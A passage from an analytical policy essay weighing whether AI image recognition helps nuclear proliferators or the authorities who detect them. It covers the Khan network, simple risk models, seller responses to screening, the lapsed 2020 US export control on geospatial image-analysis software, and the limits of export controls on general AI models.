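The ranking of the three scenarios stayed the same when six of the model's constants were changed. This is good evidence that faster growth means more risk within the model, but not evidence of which growth rate is realistic. The seven-month doubling time comes from the recent pace of some AI capabilities, and an enrichment plant doesn't become half as visible when an AI model becomes twice as capable.

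The model has no separate term for image recognition. *P* combines AI with 3D printing, simulation software and other tools, and *D* combines satellites, sensors, inspections and data analysis. The percentages therefore don't estimate how much image recognition adds to either side.

### Does AI spread differently from centrifuges?

Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that centrifuges and other hardware are a poor guide to general-purpose AI, which companies sell everywhere for ordinary work. A country probably already has people who know how to use it, just as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. AI might also provide some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked, and a weapons programme that combined AI with 3D printing might avoid suppliers who would notice its orders.

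The reply is convincing for diffusion and fairly convincing for adoption, since pointing a camera at a pump takes almost no training. It is much weaker for integration, because the pump still has to fit the rest of the plant. When Pakistan changed one machine, it had to rethink the whole enrichment programme. It is unclear whether AI can supply the missing hands-on skill, and neither the laboratory trial described earlier nor the expert survey by Bajema and Zarka gives much evidence that it can.

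Image recognition could, however, make networks like Khan's harder to expose. The authorities exposed that one because several programmes wanted the same parts. If visual search and multimodal models make substitutes easier to find, buyers will spread their orders over more products and makers, and authorities watching for a list of telltale parts will catch fewer orders. But a substitute often needs changes elsewhere in the machine, and those changes are hardest for the programmes that most need help.

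### Who holds the useful pictures and records?

If only photographs of equipment are considered, buyers often have an advantage over the authorities. A buyer needs one usable picture of an item and a public index that includes it, which a catalogue company has already compiled. The authorities need pictures of many items, ideally from many angles, and such pictures of nuclear equipment are scarce.

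The authorities' main advantage is that they can compare a shipment with past licence applications, customs declarations and intelligence about the recipient. The C4ADS pilot used trade records, without any images, to identify companies of concern. Image recognition adds to this advantage only when someone links its output to these records, which often belong to different agencies or countries.

Both sides can now get satellite images. Montgomery points out that open-source analysts have found North Korean launch sites and new Chinese missile fields, but that proliferators can learn from such discoveries which kinds of facility are easy to spot. Some signs are hard to remove, however. A building full of centrifuges gives off heat no matter how the centrifuges were made, and this heat probably helped to reveal Kangson, a secret North Korean enrichment site.

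Better recognition doesn't always help those trying to detect proliferation, even when they have plenty of data. Montgomery cites an attempt that used machine learning to search news articles for proliferation activity but missed known risks. Fake images can also help conceal a programme, and officials are left unsure whether to trust a model's result when they can't tell how it was reached.

### Who has to be right, and how often?

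A buyer using visual search needs only one correct match and can look at ten wrong ones in a few minutes, though buying the wrong item can be expensive and attract attention. Wrong matches are a bigger problem for an agency screening a marketplace, because it could face thousands of false alarms.

Over a whole programme, the odds shift towards the authorities. Suppose that each purchase has a chance *q* of leading to an alert that someone follows up, and that the programme makes *n* purchases. If the alerts are independent, the chance of at least one is

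1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each purchase has a 2% chance of exposure (*q*), a programme that makes 100 purchases has an 87% chance of being exposed at least once. Weak screening could therefore be useful against a programme that needs many items but nearly useless against someone who needs one small instrument.

The 87% figure is too high, because purchases are rarely independent. If one trusted broker makes all 100 and the screening doesn't cover that broker's sales, it will miss every one. The authorities also have to realise what an alert means and act on it. American and British intelligence knew about Khan's shipments to Libya at least three years before the BBC China interception. According to Montgomery, they let the network run until it seemed dangerous, which gave them time to learn more but also let it keep supplying its customers.

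Exposing one programme can help expose others. Once investigators understood the parts Khan sold, they could look for them in several countries, and the same photographs of those parts could train a model to recognise them in any of those countries. A proliferator who finds a good supplier has no reason to tell other proliferators, unless they are selling to them, as Khan was.

### Who can adopt the tools sooner?

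A buyer can try a new model without anyone's permission, but an inspectorate may have to get a member state's agreement, protect commercial secrets and test the software on confidential data. Allison and Herzog warn that useful algorithms can go unused for years as a result. Their example of a better approach is a dedicated programme with innovation prizes and a fast route from prototype to use. Delays also occur outside inspections. South Korea's nuclear export-control agency took up to five years to develop its review system and put it into practical use.

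Getting a tool early doesn't guarantee a large benefit, however. A buyer who adopts visual search on the first day may gain little from it if he already knows the name of every item on his list. Euratom adopted image recognition later and still saved its inspectors a great deal of reviewing.

General AI models also help both sides at once, which the smooth-versus-stepwise contrast obscures. Let *M*(*t*) be the improvement in such models, and suppose that each point of improvement adds *a* points to *P* and *b* points to *D*. If nothing else changes,

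RAI(*t*) = −30 + (*a* − *b*) × *M*(*t*)

If *b* is at least as large as *a*, the index never rises, however fast the models improve. If *a* is larger, the overtaking happens sooner when progress is faster. The basic scenarios of Allison and Herzog amount to a large *a* and a small *b*, because the steps in *D* are modelled on environmental sampling and satellite imaging, which take years to set up. Image recognition should have a larger *b* than those technologies, because an official can get a better multimodal model in an afternoon if the agency allows it.

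No one has estimated *a* or *b* for image recognition. All the measured time savings are for the authorities. That is a reason to doubt that *a* is much larger than *b*, but proliferators don't publish their results. Saved time adds to *D* only if it leads to new discoveries.

### How sellers can respond

Sellers who know that software checks their pictures can stop posting them, use less informative ones, alter them, or show the goods only to customers who ask in private. The drone sellers described earlier already kept their most revealing catalogues off the public marketplace.

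In an invented example, a system flags 1,000 listings, of which 45 are illicit and 955 are harmless. If sellers then remove the pictures from 60% of the illicit listings, the system finds only 18 of them, but the 955 false alarms remain because honest sellers haven't changed anything. The share of flagged listings that are illicit falls from 4.5% to about 1.8%. A test on old listings wouldn't show this drop, because sellers posted those pictures before they had a reason to hide anything.

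Hiding a picture makes it harder for a seller to attract customers, who want to see what condition a second-hand machine is in. Some ivory sellers post sharp photographs for much the same reason. A listing without a useful photograph is also harder to find by visual search, so sellers who evade screening this way make the same tool less useful to proliferators. This is close to the negative feedback that Montgomery describes. Buyers and sellers who already know each other would lose the least.

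Screeners could treat a missing or generic picture as a warning sign, but many honest dealers also omit pictures or use generic ones. Authorities are in a stronger position when they take the picture themselves, as with a customs scan or footage from an inspector's camera, because the seller can't withdraw it. The proliferator would have to disguise the object or keep it out of view, which is usually harder than changing a listing.

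### The 2020 US rule on satellite software

In January 2020 the United States began requiring a licence to export one kind of image-recognition software anywhere except Canada, with an exception for certain US government uses. The rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports.

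The rule was narrow. It covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite and similar images, and only if the software did all of the following:

- It let users mark examples of an object, such as a house or vehicle, through a graphical interface.
- It evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation among those examples.
- It trained the network on pictures with and without the object.
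- It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The rule did not cover a product finder for a shopping site, or a program that trained the same kind of network through typed commands with no graphical interface.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by saying that such items may give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that foreign policy reasons warrant the control. The rule doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction. Defense One's *US Government To Restrict Sale of AI for Satellite Image Analysis* connects it to the American military having far more imagery than its analysts can examine. The article also warns that the rule could discourage civilian groups from monitoring events by satellite. That would work against efforts to detect proliferation, since software that finds buildings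 in satellite images mainly helps people looking for secret sites. A proliferator could use it to check how visible a site is, but probably needs it less.

The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, objected that the rule covered widely available machine-learning applications unrelated to national security and would help foreign competitors. Despite its narrow wording, the rule could cover harmless products, because each of the four functions it describes is fairly ordinary. A determined developer could also avoid the rule by building something equally capable that didn't meet the whole description.

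The control was initially set to last one year, with two possible one-year extensions if the United States proposed an international control to the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the government did so, but the pandemic stopped Wassenaar from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. That notice extended the control for the second and last time under the ordinary procedure. Any further extension needed a published decision by a senior official.

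The control appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, updated in January 2025, still includes the entry but gives that date as its end. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, gives the same date and lists no amendment after January 2022. Unless the government has moved it to another entry, the software now falls under EAR99, the category for items that US export rules cover but the control list doesn't name.

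### Can export controls reach a general model?

A control on specialised satellite software does not cover multimodal models, which can answer questions about pictures of almost anything. Allison and Herzog want international controls extended to open-weight models that could be adapted for proliferation. Anyone can download and run open-weight models. A 2026 analysis by Kolja Brockmann for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows why extending the controls is difficult.

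Existing rules can treat an AI model as "software" or as "technology". Software needs a licence if a control list names it, or if it was specially designed or modified for developing, making or using a controlled item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for the performance or function that makes an item controlled. A general model that can recognise centrifuge parts as well as everyday objects would rarely meet either test. Freely available software is also generally exempt, which seems to include many open-weight models.

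A model trained only on photographs of restricted missile parts is a better candidate for control than a general one because, according to SIPRI, the way someone selects and labels training data can reveal what they want the model to do. But the same labelled photographs could train a screening tool for customs officers, such as the one Withorne's team had in mind. Restricting the photographs might do more harm to enforcement than to proliferators who can use a general model instead.

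Catch-all clauses cover software and technology as well as equipment, which gives governments a legal basis for stopping a company that knowingly supplies a model to a WMD programme. They are much less useful against a model that thousands of people download without stating a purpose. SIPRI adds that authorities can hardly see electronic transfers and may need audits with digital forensics to prove a violation. With a hosted model, the buyer sends in a photograph and receives an answer, so the model never has to cross a border.

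National controls also need other countries to adopt them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that several Wassenaar members have adopted similar controls on advanced technologies outside the group's formal process, and quotes Norway's view that such controls depend on as many countries as possible joining in. Many of these controls cover quantum computers and semiconductors, physical goods that few companies make. Copies of an AI model are much harder to count than these goods. Even the United States has not settled its approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the trained model private. In 2026 the government was not enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

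SIPRI still considers export controls useful, and suggests that governments publish clearer guidance and list specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. It also warns that controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. That disruption would be especially hard to justify as a way to stop buyers from finding components, because a buyer who lost access to a multimodal model could still use ordinary image search, catalogues and brokers. Export controls on the components themselves apply however the buyer found them.
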